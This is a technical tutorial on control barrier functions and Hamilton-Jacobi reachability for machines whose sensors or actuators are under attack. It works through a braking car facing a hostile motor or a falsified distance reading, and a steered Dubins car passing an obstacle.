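# Control Barrier Functions and Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Machines Whose Sensors or Actuators Are Under Attack

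## Safe sets, barrier functions, reachability and the attacks they must withstand

A cyber-physical system is a physical machine or process that software controls through sensors and actuators. Cars, drones, airliners, medical implants, waterworks and power grids are examples. Sensors measure what the machine is doing, a computer works out a command, and actuators (motors, valves, brakes, rudders) carry it out. In *Cyber-Physical Systems Security Knowledge Area*, Cardenas (2019) traces the term to Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation, who coined it in 2006 so that people working on different machines could study their common problems together.

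Control theory has two main mathematical frameworks for keeping a machine out of danger. A control barrier function (CBF) is a formula that scores how safe the machine's present condition is, and a small program can use it to correct unsafe commands as they arrive. Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability is a computation, usually done before the machine runs, that finds every condition from which a controller can still guarantee safety against the worst disturbance. In their basic form, both assume that the controller knows the machine's condition and that the actuators carry out its commands. An attacker who falsifies a sensor or takes over a motor breaks one of those assumptions. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on which parts of the system the attacker can manipulate and what the designer allowed for.

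### The constraint set and the safe set

The state of a machine, written x, is the list of numbers that together with the inputs determines how it moves next. For a car driving straight at a wall, two numbers will do: the distance p to the wall and the speed v. The input u is whatever the controller gets to choose, here the acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes. Most work on CBFs assumes a control-affine model,

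x' = f(x) + g(x)u

where x' is the rate of change of the state, f describes how the state moves when the input is zero, and g describes how strongly the input pushes on each part of it. "Affine" means that u appears only multiplied by g(x), never squared or inside a sine. The functions f and g themselves can be as nonlinear as the physics requires. For the car, p' = −v and v' = u, so f = (−v, 0) and g = (0, 1). Real actuators have limits, so u has to come from a set U of admissible inputs.

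The constraint set contains the states that break no safety rule at this moment. For the car, these are the states with p ≥ 0, where it has not gone through the wall. The controller can't treat all of them as safe. A car one metre from the wall and approaching it at 30 metres per second is in the constraint set, but its brakes take off only 8 metres per second every second, so it needs about 56 metres to stop and no command can prevent the crash. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors*, say the main challenge in finding a safe control is that the constraint set may contain states like this, from which a violation is inevitable.

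A safe set is therefore usually smaller. It is a set of states inside the constraint set in which the controller can keep the system, and the usual way to describe it is by a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside, so that the safe set is h(x) ≥ 0. (Some authors use the opposite sign. Here positive always means safe.)

Safety requires forward invariance, which means that a system that starts in the set never leaves it. The mathematician Mitio Nagumo worked out when this holds in a 1942 German-language paper, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. In modern notation, his result is that the set h(x) ≥ 0 is forward invariant exactly when h' ≥ 0 at every boundary point, provided the gradient ∇h does not vanish on the boundary. Checking the boundary is enough because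 a continuous trajectory cannot leave the set without crossing its boundary. For a machine with inputs, the condition becomes that at every boundary point, some admissible input u makes ∇h·(f + gu) ≥ 0. This product is the rate at which h changes as the machine moves with velocity f + gu.

### Control barrier functions and the quadratic-program filter

Nagumo's theorem constrains the system only at the boundary of the set. A controller built on it alone could apply any command inside the set and then change it abruptly at the boundary, which in practice causes chattering. In 2004 Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates, functions that prove a system without inputs can never reach an unsafe region. Early attempts to extend the idea to controllers were too restrictive because they in effect required h' ≥ 0 everywhere in the set. Under that rule a car could never move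 closer to danger, even from a kilometre away.

The present definition sits between the two. A function h is a CBF if, at every state in the region of interest,

max over u in U of ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the highest rate of change of h that the controller can achieve from x. On the right, α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set, α(h) is large, so h may fall quickly. The permitted rate of fall shrinks near the boundary and reaches zero at h = 0, where the inequality reduces to Nagumo's condition. The most common choice is α(h) = γh with γ > 0, and a larger γ lets the machine approach the boundary faster.

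Why does h then stay non-negative? Suppose the controller always picks an input that satisfies the condition, so that h' ≥ −γh along the whole trajectory. The derivative of e^(γt)h(t) is e^(γt)(h' + γh), which is never negative. So e^(γt)h(t) never drops below its starting value h(0), and dividing through gives

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt)

If h starts at 10 and γ is 1 per second, h is at least about 3.7 after one second and about 1.4 after two, and it can approach zero without ever becoming negative.

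For a general α, the proof compares h with the solution y of y' = −α(y) that starts from the same value. Because α(0) = 0, y stops falling if it reaches zero, and so never becomes negative. Whenever h comes down to y, it is falling no faster than y, so h cannot drop below y. Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert (2025) give the argument in this form in *Viscosity CBFs*. They see the limit on how fast the system may approach the boundary as the main advantage of CBFs, since Nagumo's theorem is already enough to establish invariance.

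The comparison requires a Lipschitz controller that gives a suitable input at every state. Lipschitz means that the controller's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state. Such a controller may not exist. Hirsch and her coauthors give a simple example in which a point moves on a line with x' = u, where u may only be −1 or +1, and h = 1 − x². At every state, one of the two inputs satisfies the CBF condition. But the only Lipschitz controllers are "always −1" and "always +1", and each eventually drives the point out of the safe set.

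*Control Barrier Functions*, a tutorial overview by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), states the main theorem for any h whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary of the safe set: every Lipschitz controller that satisfies the CBF condition makes the set forward invariant. If the condition also holds in a region outside the set, the same controllers drive the state back after noise or a modelling error has pushed it out. Conversely, if a safe set is closed and bounded and some controller can keep the system in it, then h satisfies the condition on that set for some α, so requiring the condition sacrifices very little generality. The condition doesn't provide a way to find h, which is the hard part for a complicated machine.

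Given an h, enforcing the condition is easy. A safety filter is a program that changes a proposed command as little as needed to keep the system safe. The proposal u_nom can come from a driver, an autopilot or a neural network, and at each instant the filter solves

minimise ½|u − u_nom|² over u in U, subject to ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

At any instant, x is a list of known numbers, so the constraint is linear in u. If the limits in U are also linear, the problem is a quadratic program (QP), which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. Computers solve small QPs very fast. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, mention closely related QP controllers running 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars.

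With a single constraint and no input limits, the filter doesn't need a solver. Let c = ∇h·f + (∇h·g)u_nom + α(h) be the slack that the proposed command u_nom leaves in the constraint. If c ≥ 0, the filter leaves the command unchanged. If c < 0, it adds −c(∇h·g)ᵀ/|∇h·g|², the smallest correction that raises the slack to zero.

That formula divides by |∇h·g|², so it is undefined where the input has no immediate effect on h. The obvious choice for the car, h = p, has this problem because its rate of change is −v, which does not include the brake input. The filter therefore cannot affect whether the constraint holds. A usable h has to combine distance and speed. Input limits cause a separate problem, because an h that works with unlimited braking may leave the QP with no solution once U contains only the braking the car can produce.

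*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, 2014) presented the first modern filter and applied it to a car following another car. Holding the driver's chosen speed was a soft goal, which the QP could relax. Keeping a distance in metres of at least half the speed in kilometres per hour was a hard constraint. The barrier grew to infinity at the edge of the safe set. The 2016 journal version by Ames and colleagues added the form used today, which falls to zero at the edge, partly because unbounded values are undesirable in an embedded computer. This form is also defined outside the set, which is useful if the machine leaves the set and needs to return.

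### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A CBF designer proposes an h and then checks it, whereas HJ reachability computes the safe set from the constraint. It starts from a function ℓ with ℓ(x) ≥ 0 on the constraint set (for the car, ℓ = p) and a model x' = F(x, u, d). The disturbance d, which can represent wind, model error or an opponent, takes values in a bounded set D. By convention, time runs from some negative t up to 0.

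The score of a trajectory is the smallest value that ℓ takes along it. One dip below zero makes the score negative, however well the rest of the run went. The value function is the score when the controller plays its best against the worst disturbance:

V(x, t) = min over disturbance strategies, max over control signals, of the smallest ℓ(x(s)) for s between t and 0

This is a game between the controller and the disturbance, which have exactly opposed aims, and the result depends on what each player knows. The standard assumption is that the disturbance can respond to everything the controller has done up to and including the present instant, but not to what it will do later. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, chose this assumption, which favours the disturbance, because they would rather overestimate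 the unsafe region than underestimate it. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, justify applying it to wind, which does not react to the pilot, on the grounds that among all possible gusts there is one that happens to be the worst for whatever the pilot does.

The states with V(x, t) ≥ 0 form the viability kernel, the largest set of states from which the controller can satisfy the constraints over the whole time horizon. The car one metre from the wall at full speed has ℓ = 1 but a negative V, so it is outside the kernel. Lengthening the horizon can only shrink the kernel, and in the limit it becomes the largest subset of the constraint set that a controller can keep invariant forever. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) points out that, for systems without disturbance, every valid CBF for the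 same constraint has its safe set inside this limiting set. Hand-made CBFs often cover strictly less of it. The states outside the kernel form the backward reachable tube of the failure region, which contains every state from which the disturbance can force a violation at some time within the horizon. A backward reachable set includes only the states from which it can force a violation at the final time.

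Nobody computes V by trying out all the strategies. It is the solution of a partial differential equation:

0 = min{ ℓ(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V·F(x, u, d) }, with V(x, 0) = ℓ(x)

When no time is left, the worst margin still to come is the current margin, so the end condition is V(x, 0) = ℓ(x). The computation starts from this condition and works backwards in time.

The product ∇V·F is the rate at which V changes because the state is moving. The controller chooses u to make this rate as large as possible, and the disturbance chooses d to make it as small as possible. Because the minimum over d is inside the maximum over u, the disturbance has the advantage of choosing d in response to u. The term ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes with time when the state is held fixed. It is never negative, because less remaining time means fewer chances for failure.

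The expression ℓ − V keeps V from exceeding ℓ, since the worst margin over a run cannot be better than the margin at its start. The outer minimum equals zero only if both expressions inside it are at least zero and one of them is zero. Where V is less than ℓ, the worst margin still lies ahead, and V stays constant along the trajectory if both sides play optimally. Where V equals ℓ, the current margin is already the worst, because the controller can keep it from falling further.

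The approach grew out of Rufus Isaacs's work on pursuit and evasion games. The 2005 paper gave a formulation well suited to computation. If a game considers only the final instant, a controller can count as avoiding an obstacle even if it drives into it and out the other side before time runs out. Mitchell and colleagues fixed this by letting the disturbance freeze the motion at any time, and proved that the modified game gives the intended unsafe region. Earlier formulations either produced discontinuous solutions, which are hard to approximate accurately, or were wrong for some nonconvex problems. Even so, the computation needed to find V on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

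In July 2026, *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) corrected the 2005 theorem, which lacks a convexity condition: if the disturbance can produce two different velocities from the same state and input, it must also be able to produce every mixture of them. In the paper's counterexample, a point drifts towards a single-point obstacle. The controller pushes sideways with any strength from −1 to 1, while the disturbance must push with exactly −1 or exactly +1. The value at the start is zero, which makes the state unsafe under the old theorem, but the controller can always miss the obstacle. The mistake matters little in practice because it affects only states where the value is exactly zero, and it can only misclassify a safe state as unsafe. A strictly positive value guarantees safety either way. Whether zero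 counts as safe depends partly on whether touching the boundary is a violation, which varies between papers.

V also yields a controller, which applies the u that achieves the maximum in the equation. Using this controller all the time is too conservative, because wherever V = ℓ it keeps the machine from moving any closer to the boundary. The usual remedy is to apply the nominal command until V is nearly zero and then switch to the safe one, but this tends to produce jerky motion. The −α(h) term in a CBF avoids both problems, and the control barrier-value function (CBVF) adds a similar term to the HJ equation. A robust CBF, in turn, uses the worst-case disturbance from HJ reachability and requires max over u of min over d of ∇h·F(x, u, d) ≥ −α(h).

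### Sensor attacks, actuator attacks and ordinary failures

All of this assumes access to the true state x, but a real filter uses an estimate of x computed from sensor readings. *Physical AI*, an October 2026 survey, therefore treats correct optimisation as only one of a filter's requirements. It also requires fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, feasible corrective actions, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

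An attack on a sensor gives the controller a false estimate of the state. Suppose the car that needs 56 metres to stop is 40 metres from the wall, and a falsified reading puts it at 80. The filter solves its QP without error, but it enforces the inequality at the falsified position and so lets the car continue towards the wall.

An attack on an actuator leaves the controller's state information intact, but the input that acts on the wheels differs from the one the filter sent to satisfy the CBF condition. The controller may detect the attack quickly, since the sensors still work. How much this helps depends on how much control authority remains through the unaffected actuators.

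False data injection is any attack that replaces or adds to sensor readings or actuator commands. Attackers can also delay or block messages, so that the controller works from old data or its commands never arrive. Cardenas marks eight points of attack around a control loop, including the links that carry these messages and the controller itself. A safety filter offers no protection if the attacker controls the computer it runs on.

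Confirmed attacks with physical effects are uncommon, but they happen. According to Cardenas, the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, altered data in both directions at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, sending wrong speeds to centrifuge motors until the machines broke, without the operators noticing. In April 2025 intruders opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger in western Norway and released about 500 litres of water a second for four hours. That August, the head of Norway's Police Security Service publicly blamed pro-Russian hackers.

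Attacks differ from the sensor noise and component faults that engineers have long dealt with. Sensor noise is random. Its errors are as likely to be too high as too low, and large ones are rare, so averaging removes much of it. A fault can be large and permanent, as when a sensor sticks or a motor fails, but faults are undirected and seldom coincide, so redundancy works well against them. Operators design power grids to survive the loss of any one component, and a fault-detection system can drop a sensor whose readings differ from those of its neighbours, provided there are enough neighbours.

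An attacker chooses which errors to introduce, when, and in what combination, and may know exactly which checks are in place. If two sensors each fail one day in a thousand, independently, both fail on the same day once in a million days. An attacker with access to both can falsify them together, so the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies. Cardenas describes research in which false data that match a plausible configuration of a power grid can pass the check for bad data, and false readings too small to raise an alarm can, over a long enough time, steer a system into a dangerous condition. A guarantee against an attacker therefore has to rest on a limit to what the attacker can do, such as the number of sensors they control or the size of the change they can make to a command, rather than on how likely the errors are.

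HJ reachability can account for attacks because it does not rely on probabilities. V is computed for the most damaging disturbance in D at every instant, so a human adversary confined to D can do no worse. Mitchell and colleagues allow the second player to represent an adversary's control signal, a bounded disturbance or an uncertain parameter. A designer can therefore treat a hijacked motor of known strength as part of d instead of u, but this shrinks the viability kernel. The treatment may also be too pessimistic, as they concede, because it lets a quantity that actually drifts slowly jump between extremes at any moment.

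A falsified sensor is harder to include, because the disturbance d acts on the machine's dynamics, while the control law derived from the equation still takes the true state as its input. To cover false readings, the designer has to add an assumption about how far the state estimate can be from the true state, or about which sensors are uncompromised.

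## A braking car worked by both methods, first without and then with an attacker

The car driving at a wall has only two state variables, so it is simple enough to work through by hand. Its maximum braking is now a = 7 m/s², and the controller applies braking b between 0 and a. The model is p' = −v and v' = −b, and the constraint is again p ≥ 0.

### The stopping distance as the largest safe set

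The value function V is the shortest distance to the wall that the car reaches when the controller plays its best. No command slows the car by more than a, so after s seconds its speed is at least v − as and its distance from the wall is at most p − vs + as²/2. Full braking reaches both limits at once, so nothing beats it at any moment before the car stops. The car stops after v/a seconds, and putting s = v/a into the distance gives

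V = p − v²/(2a)

The HJ safe set is therefore p ≥ v²/(2a), where v²/(2a) is the ordinary stopping distance. That distance is 400/14 = 28.6 m at 20 m/s and 7.1 m at 10 m/s.

This V also satisfies the HJ equation. Its gradient is (1, −v/a), so V changes at the rate −v + (v/a)b. The maximum rate is zero, at b = a, as the equation requires wherever V is less than ℓ = p. The formula holds for any horizon long enough for the car to stop, which takes 2.86 seconds from 20 m/s. Over a shorter horizon the safe set is larger. With one second left, 16.5 m is enough at 20 m/s, but only because the horizon ends before the car would hit the wall.

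A designer who cannot solve the equation can sometimes find the same set by simulating one manoeuvre. Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025), in *Braking within Barriers*, do this for cars braking on roads where the left and right wheels have different grip. They choose a backup controller that respects the brake limits and a small backup set in which that controller can keep the car. A state counts as safe if the backup manoeuvre, simulated from that state for a fixed time, satisfies the constraints throughout and ends in the backup set. For the car and the wall, the manoeuvre can be full braking and the backup set can be standing still. The result is again p ≥ v²/(2a), but only for speeds from which the car can stop within the simulated time. A two-second simulation, for example, cannot certify any speed above 14 m/s. A gentler backup manoeuvre would give a smaller set.

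### A barrier that keeps a fixed time gap

Many drivers learn a simpler rule of staying a fixed number of seconds behind whatever is ahead. The corresponding barrier is h = p − Tv, where T is the gap in seconds. Ames and colleagues used T = 1.8 for cruise control, which makes the minimum distance in metres half the speed in kilometres per hour.

As the car moves, h changes at the rate −v + Tb, which full braking raises to −v + Ta. On the boundary h = 0 this rate must not be negative, so the barrier is valid only for

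v ≤ Ta

With T = 1.8 the limit is 12.6 m/s. Suppose the car is doing 20 m/s at 36 m from the wall, on the boundary of the time-gap set. Even under full braking, h falls at 7.4 m/s, so the QP has no solution. The car can still stop with 7.4 m to spare, so it is inside the HJ safe set even though the brakes cannot keep it in the time-gap set.

*Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) has a simulated example of this failure. A car with braking limited to a quarter of gravity follows another at a constant speed, and the filter enforces the 1.8-second gap. After 5.9 seconds the filter reaches the brake limit and the car leaves the set. This happens because, by the inequality above, the barrier stops being valid once the car closes on the one ahead faster than Ta. A quarter of gravity is 2.45 m/s², so Ta is only 4.4 m/s.

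To handle speeds up to 20 m/s with the full 7 m/s² of braking, T has to be 20/7 = 2.86 seconds. At 20 m/s the barrier then requires 57.1 m, twice the stopping distance. The ratio is larger at lower speeds, because the required distance shrinks in proportion to the speed while the stopping distance shrinks with its square. At 10 m/s the barrier requires 28.6 m although the car can stop in 7.1 m, and at 5 m/s the distances are 14.3 m and 1.8 m.

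*Optimal Control Barrier Functions* (Beaver, 2024) compares a linear barrier with one built from the stopping distance in a cruise-control simulation. The linear barrier made the car brake earlier than necessary. Beaver attributes this to the barrier's shape rather than a poor choice of parameters, because the highest safe speed grows with the square root of the distance and a straight line underestimates that curve.

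Ames and colleagues had already included the squared speed in their barriers wherever the inputs had limits. In their lane-keeping example, the distance to the edge of the lane replaces p and the sideways speed replaces v, but the term v²/(2a) is the same. For cruise control they derived two barriers, one exact apart from drag and one with a simpler formula and a smaller safe set. In simulation, the simpler barrier kept the car further behind the car ahead.

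### When the filter starts to brake

The function h = p − v²/(2a) is a valid CBF at every speed, because full braking always keeps it from falling. With α(h) = h/2, the filter's condition is −v + (v/a)b ≥ −h/2, which rearranges to

b ≥ a(1 − h/(2v))

At 40 m and 20 m/s, h is 11.4 m and the filter requires 5 m/s² of braking. If the driver does not brake, the filter starts braking at 68.6 m, long before the car reaches its stopping distance of 28.6 m.

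The optimal HJ controller brakes the car fully whenever it is moving towards the wall, even from a kilometre away. *Comparison between safety methods control barrier function vs. reachability analysis* (Li, 2021) gives a formula for switching to this controller only near the boundary, with a small threshold on V to guard against numerical errors. With the threshold at zero, the switching controller does nothing until 28.6 m and then brakes fully.

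The table shows the least braking, in m/s², that each rule demands of a car doing 20 m/s.

| Distance to wall | Time gap of 2.86 s, α(h) = h/2 | Stopping distance, α(h) = h/2 | Stopping distance, α(h) = 2h | Switch at the HJ boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 m | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 m | no solution | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 m | no solution | 5.9 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 30 m | no solution | 6.8 | 6.0 | 0 |
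| 28.6 m | no solution | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The controllers can be conservative in two ways: their safe set can be smaller than necessary, which depends on h, or they can intervene earlier than necessary, which depends on α. At this speed, the time-gap barrier excludes every state between 28.6 and 57.1 m, and no choice of α recovers them. The controllers in the last three columns share the largest possible safe set and differ only in how early they brake.

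A larger set doesn't guarantee later braking. With a very steep α, the time-gap filter wouldn't intervene until about 57 m, while the stopping-distance filter with α(h) = h/2 intervenes from 68.6 m. Braking too early is therefore not enough alone to show whether h or α should be changed.

Choi and colleagues varied only the second form in a simulation of a similar machine, with a position, a speed, a limited acceleration and a bounded disturbance. They computed a CBVF for rates γ of 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and all three have the same safe set. In each run, a simple controller steered the machine from the same starting state toward a target point. The machine reached the target only with γ = 0.5. At the lower rates, the filter prevented this, although the route was safe.

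Beaver argues that a designer who wants a comfortable ride should write comfort into the controller's objective, rather than get it by accident from the early braking that a poor barrier causes. Beaver's filter does nothing until the car is almost at the boundary. An ordinary filter can approximate this behavior arbitrarily closely if α is steep enough, but on a real machine, noise and disturbances soon outweigh the benefit of a steeper α.

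Besides being more comfortable, the gradual filter keeps some braking capacity in reserve. If the driver of the 20 m/s car never brakes, the filter with α(h) = h/2 increases braking to about 4.4 m/s², then eases off as the car creeps towards the wall, so it never needs the last third of the brakes. The switching controller needs all 7 m/s² for 2.86 seconds, and if the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 6, the car hits the wall. In that case the value of a matters more than the choice of controller, and an attacker may be able to change it.

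### Part of the brakes in an attacker's hands

Suppose the friction brakes, which have protected wiring, supply up to 5 m/s² of braking, and an electric motor that an attacker can control supplies the other 2 m/s². The motor can slow the car or speed it up by as much as 2 m/s². If b now stands for the friction braking alone, the speed follows v' = −b + d, where b is between 0 and 5 and the attacker chooses d between −2 and 2.

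If the motor fails, the car still has 5 m/s² of secure braking and needs 400/10 = 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. An attacker who controls the motor can use it to cancel part of the secure braking, which leaves 3 m/s² and a stopping distance of 400/6 = 66.7 m. With the motor working normally, the car stops in 28.6 m, so an attacker who controls less than a third of the braking can more than double the stopping distance. A car that begins full secure braking 40 m from the wall, which is far enough if the motor has failed, hits the wall at 12.6 m/s if an attacker is using the motor against the brakes.

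The split between the two parts matters more than their sum. If one more metre per second squared moves from the secure part to the vulnerable one, making the split 4 and 3, the stopping distance becomes 200 m. At 3.5 each, the attacker can keep the car from slowing at all, so no distance is safe for a moving car.

With the hostile motor as the disturbance d, the HJ value function becomes V = p − v²/6, since 3 m/s² is what remains in the worst case, and its rate of change is

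−v + (v/3)b − (v/3)d

The controller maximises this rate and the attacker minimises it. With b = 5 and d = 2, the rate is zero, as the HJ equation requires.

The attacker enters a CBF in the same way. Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas (2022), in *Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees*, split the inputs into a secure part and a vulnerable part, which the attacker may set to any admissible value. They assume that the designer knows which inputs are vulnerable. Near the boundary of the safe set, they require some secure input to keep the barrier from falling whatever the attacker does. This is the max-min condition of a robust CBF without its −α(h) term. With the term, the filter for h = p − v²/6 and α(h) = h/2 demands

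b ≥ 5 − 3h/(2v)

A car at 20 m/s must therefore apply some secure braking from 133 m away, compared with 68.6 m when all the brakes were trustworthy. It has to brake this early on every approach, including the great majority in which nobody attacks it.

Some designs are more cautious than the attack requires. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that many robust CBFs replace the minimum over d with an upper bound on the harm d can do, which often shrinks the safe set. For the car, the hostile motor lowers the rate of h by 2v/3, which is 13.3 m/s at a speed of 20 m/s but only 3.3 m/s at 5 m/s. If the designer subtracts 13.3 m/s at every speed, then at 5 m/s the filter requires 11 m/s² of braking at the boundary, more than twice what the secure brakes can provide. To make the constraint feasible again, the designer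 would have to exclude some states that are safe.

### Who moves first

In the braking car example, the attacker gains nothing by choosing second, because b and d appear in separate terms of the rate above. The controller's best choice is b = 5 for every d, and the attacker's best choice is d = 2 for every b, so max over b of min over d equals min over d of max over b.

This equality is the Isaacs condition. *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (2026) assumes it for models of the form x' = f(x) + G(x)u + E(x)d. The condition always holds for these models when u and d have separate limits, as in the car, because u and d appear in separate terms of the product with ∇V. *Risk-Minimizing Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Differential Game via Path Integral Control* (2023) interchanges the minimum and the maximum in the same way for a game in which random noise also moves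 the state.

The order in which the controller and attacker choose can matter when their inputs are multiplied together. Suppose the attacker cannot set the motor command but can reverse its sign. If the controller sees the current sign before it chooses, it compensates and the car brakes at the full 7 m/s², stopping in 28.6 m. If the attacker chooses second, it can make any nonzero motor command push the car forward. The best command is then zero, so the car brakes at 5 m/s² and stops in 40 m.

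Even with additive inputs, knowing what the attacker is doing lets a controller apply less of the secure braking while the motor is behaving properly, though it doesn't enlarge the safe set, which must allow for the worst d regardless. Garg and his coauthors build on this with a detector that switches to the cautious control law only after it flags an attack.

Detecting the attack does not by itself make the car safe in states between 28.6 and 66.7 m. If an attacker takes control of the motor at 50 m and keeps it, the car cannot stop in time even if the controller detects the attack immediately. Limiting the length of the attack does help. If the attacker controls the motor for only one second, the car travels 18.5 m and slows to 17 m/s during the attack, then needs another 20.6 m to stop, for a total of 39.1 m. The recovery condition for a quadrotor in the same paper can be relaxed in a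 similar way when attacks are short and far enough apart.

A designer can also limit the damage in advance. Garg, Cardenas and Sanfelice (2021), in *Sampling based Computation of Viability Domain to Prevent Safety Violations by Attackers*, choose the starting states and the input limits together so that an attacker who takes over the vulnerable inputs can't force a safety violation. Capping the car's motor at 1 m/s² cuts the guaranteed stopping distance under attack from 66.7 m to 50 m. It also lengthens the stopping distance without an attack from 28.6 m to 33.3 m, because the car can brake at only 6 m/s² instead of 7 m/s². Alternatively, the designer can keep the motor's original limit and lower the car's speed. At 13.1 m/s, the car stops within the original 28.6 m even if an attacker controls the motor.

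### A false position reading

In the next case, the controller commands the motor again, and the attacker falsifies the distance sensor instead. The controller reads y = p + e, where the attacker can choose any error e between −5 and 5 m. The speed reading stays correct.

The equations of motion do not change. The brakes still deliver 7 m/s², the value function is still p − v²/14, and a car doing 20 m/s can still stop within 28.6 m. But the controller can no longer determine the true distance p exactly, only that it lies between y − 5 and y + 5.

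If the controller trusts the reading, the car will crash. With the reading 5 m too high, the switching controller starts to brake 5 m too late, and the car hits the wall at √(2 × 7 × 5) = 8.4 m/s. The impact speed is the same for every approach speed above 8.4 m/s, because the car always needs another 5 m to stop. The gradual filter with α(h) = h/2 lowers the impact speed but does not prevent the crash. If the driver never brakes, a car that approaches at 20 m/s hits the wall at about 4 m/s.

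A safe controller has to choose a command that works for every position the reading allows. For the wall this is easy, because the nearest possible position is always the most dangerous one and braking is the right response to all of them. The controller can act as if the car were at y − 5, which gives the condition

y − 5 ≥ v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s the reading must therefore be at least 33.6 m. The filter can use the same subtraction by replacing h with h_low = y − 5 − v²/(2a), which is never more than the true h. If the braking keeps h' ≥ −h_low/2, then h' ≥ −h/2, and the true h stays non-negative however the attacker varies the error within its limits. At a reading of 40 m and a speed of 20 m/s, the required braking rises from 5 to 5.9 m/s². If the attacker makes the reading too low, h_low can become negative and the formula can give a value above 7 m/s². Full braking is still enough then, because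 it keeps the true h from falling.

The attacker can no longer cause a crash but can still make the car stop too early. If the attacker makes the reading 5 m too low, the controller subtracts another 5 m and treats the car as 10 m closer to the wall than it is. The switching controller then brakes 38.6 m from the wall and stops the car 10 m short of it.

Past position readings help the controller only if the attacker lets the error change. Since the speed reading is correct, the controller knows how far the car has travelled between two position readings, and it can shift the earlier range of possible positions forward by that distance and compare it with the range from the new reading. If the error has changed, the two ranges overlap only partly and the uncertainty shrinks. If the error stays at 5 m, the two ranges coincide, so the range remains 10 m wide until the car stops.

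The hostile motor adds 38.1 m to the required distance at 20 m/s and 9.5 m at 10 m/s, because its effect grows with the square of the speed. The false position adds 5 m at any speed, but the effect of other sensor attacks can depend on speed. If the speed reading could be 1 m/s too low, for example, the margin would be 2.9 m at a reading of 20 m/s and 1.5 m at 10 m/s.

Sensor attacks are often harder to handle than in the wall example, where one command is safe for all the possible positions. If the car could steer and the readings placed an obstacle either slightly to the left or slightly to the right, the safe command for one case might cause a crash in the other, and subtracting a margin from a single estimate would not determine which way to turn. When several separate states are plausible, the controller needs one command that satisfies a barrier condition for each of them. *Safety of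 Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) shows that for linear systems the number of such conditions is finite.

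## A steered car: the two methods compared and then joined

The controller of the braking car only had to decide how hard to brake. A car that steers must also choose which side of an obstacle to pass. The usual model for this problem is the Dubins car, named after the mathematician Lester Dubins, who worked out its shortest paths in 1957. It moves at a constant speed v, so it can neither stop nor reverse, and the controller chooses only the turning rate ω, up to a limit ω_max in either direction. Three numbers make up the state, the position (p₁, p₂) and the heading θ:

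p₁' = v cos θ, p₂' = v sin θ, θ' = ω

At the maximum turning rate the car drives in a circle of radius r = v/ω_max.

### One obstacle, both methods

Li ran both methods on this model in 2021. The car has speed 1 and a turning rate between −3 and 3. It starts at (−5, 3), facing along the first axis, and has to reach a circle of radius 0.5 around (4, 2). If it drove straight ahead, it would hit an obstacle of radius 2 around (0, 2). Li left out disturbances because the classical CBF does not account for them.

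HJ reachability can treat the goal and the obstacle in one computation, which finds the states from which the car can reach the goal without touching the obstacle. A barrier only keeps the car safe, so something else has to steer it toward the goal. In the CBF method as Li presents it, the QP contains a second constraint built from a control Lyapunov function, which decreases as the car approaches the goal. The QP may relax this constraint but not the barrier constraint.

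Both controllers reached the goal without a collision. Li plots the two routes but reports no travel times or sizes of safe sets. Li also gives no formula for the barrier, which came from a software toolbox whose CBF code Li calls experimental. The test therefore shows that both methods can steer the car safely to its goal, but not which method leaves it more room.

The task was probably too easy to separate them anyway. Suppose the car is heading straight at the centre of an obstacle of radius R, from a distance D. The best it can do is turn as hard as possible to either side. The centre of its turning circle is then √(D² + r²) from the centre of the obstacle, and the car misses if that distance is at least R + r, which means

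D ≥ √(R² + 2Rr)

With Li's numbers, r is 1/3, so the car can still escape at D = 2.31, only 0.31 from the edge of the obstacle. The viability kernel excludes little more than a thin layer in front of the obstacle. If the turning limit were 0.5 instead of 3, r would be 2 and the car would have to start turning at least 1.46 from the edge.

A barrier that uses only position, such as h = D − R, fails as h = p did for the braking car, because its rate of change does not contain the input. A usable barrier has to include the heading. One choice is h_left, the distance from the obstacle's centre to the centre of the car's left turning circle, minus (R + r). While h_left ≥ 0, the car can circle to the left forever without touching the obstacle. Steering fully left keeps the centre of that circle fixed, so h_left stays constant and the CBF condition holds for any α.

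This barrier is valid but conservative. When the car passes an obstacle on its left, the left turning circle lies between the car and the obstacle, so the car has to stay at least 2r from the obstacle's edge. That distance is 0.67 with Li's turning limit and 4 with the lower one, although in both cases the car could safely drive right along the edge. The mirror image, h_right, requires the same unnecessary distance when the obstacle is on the right.

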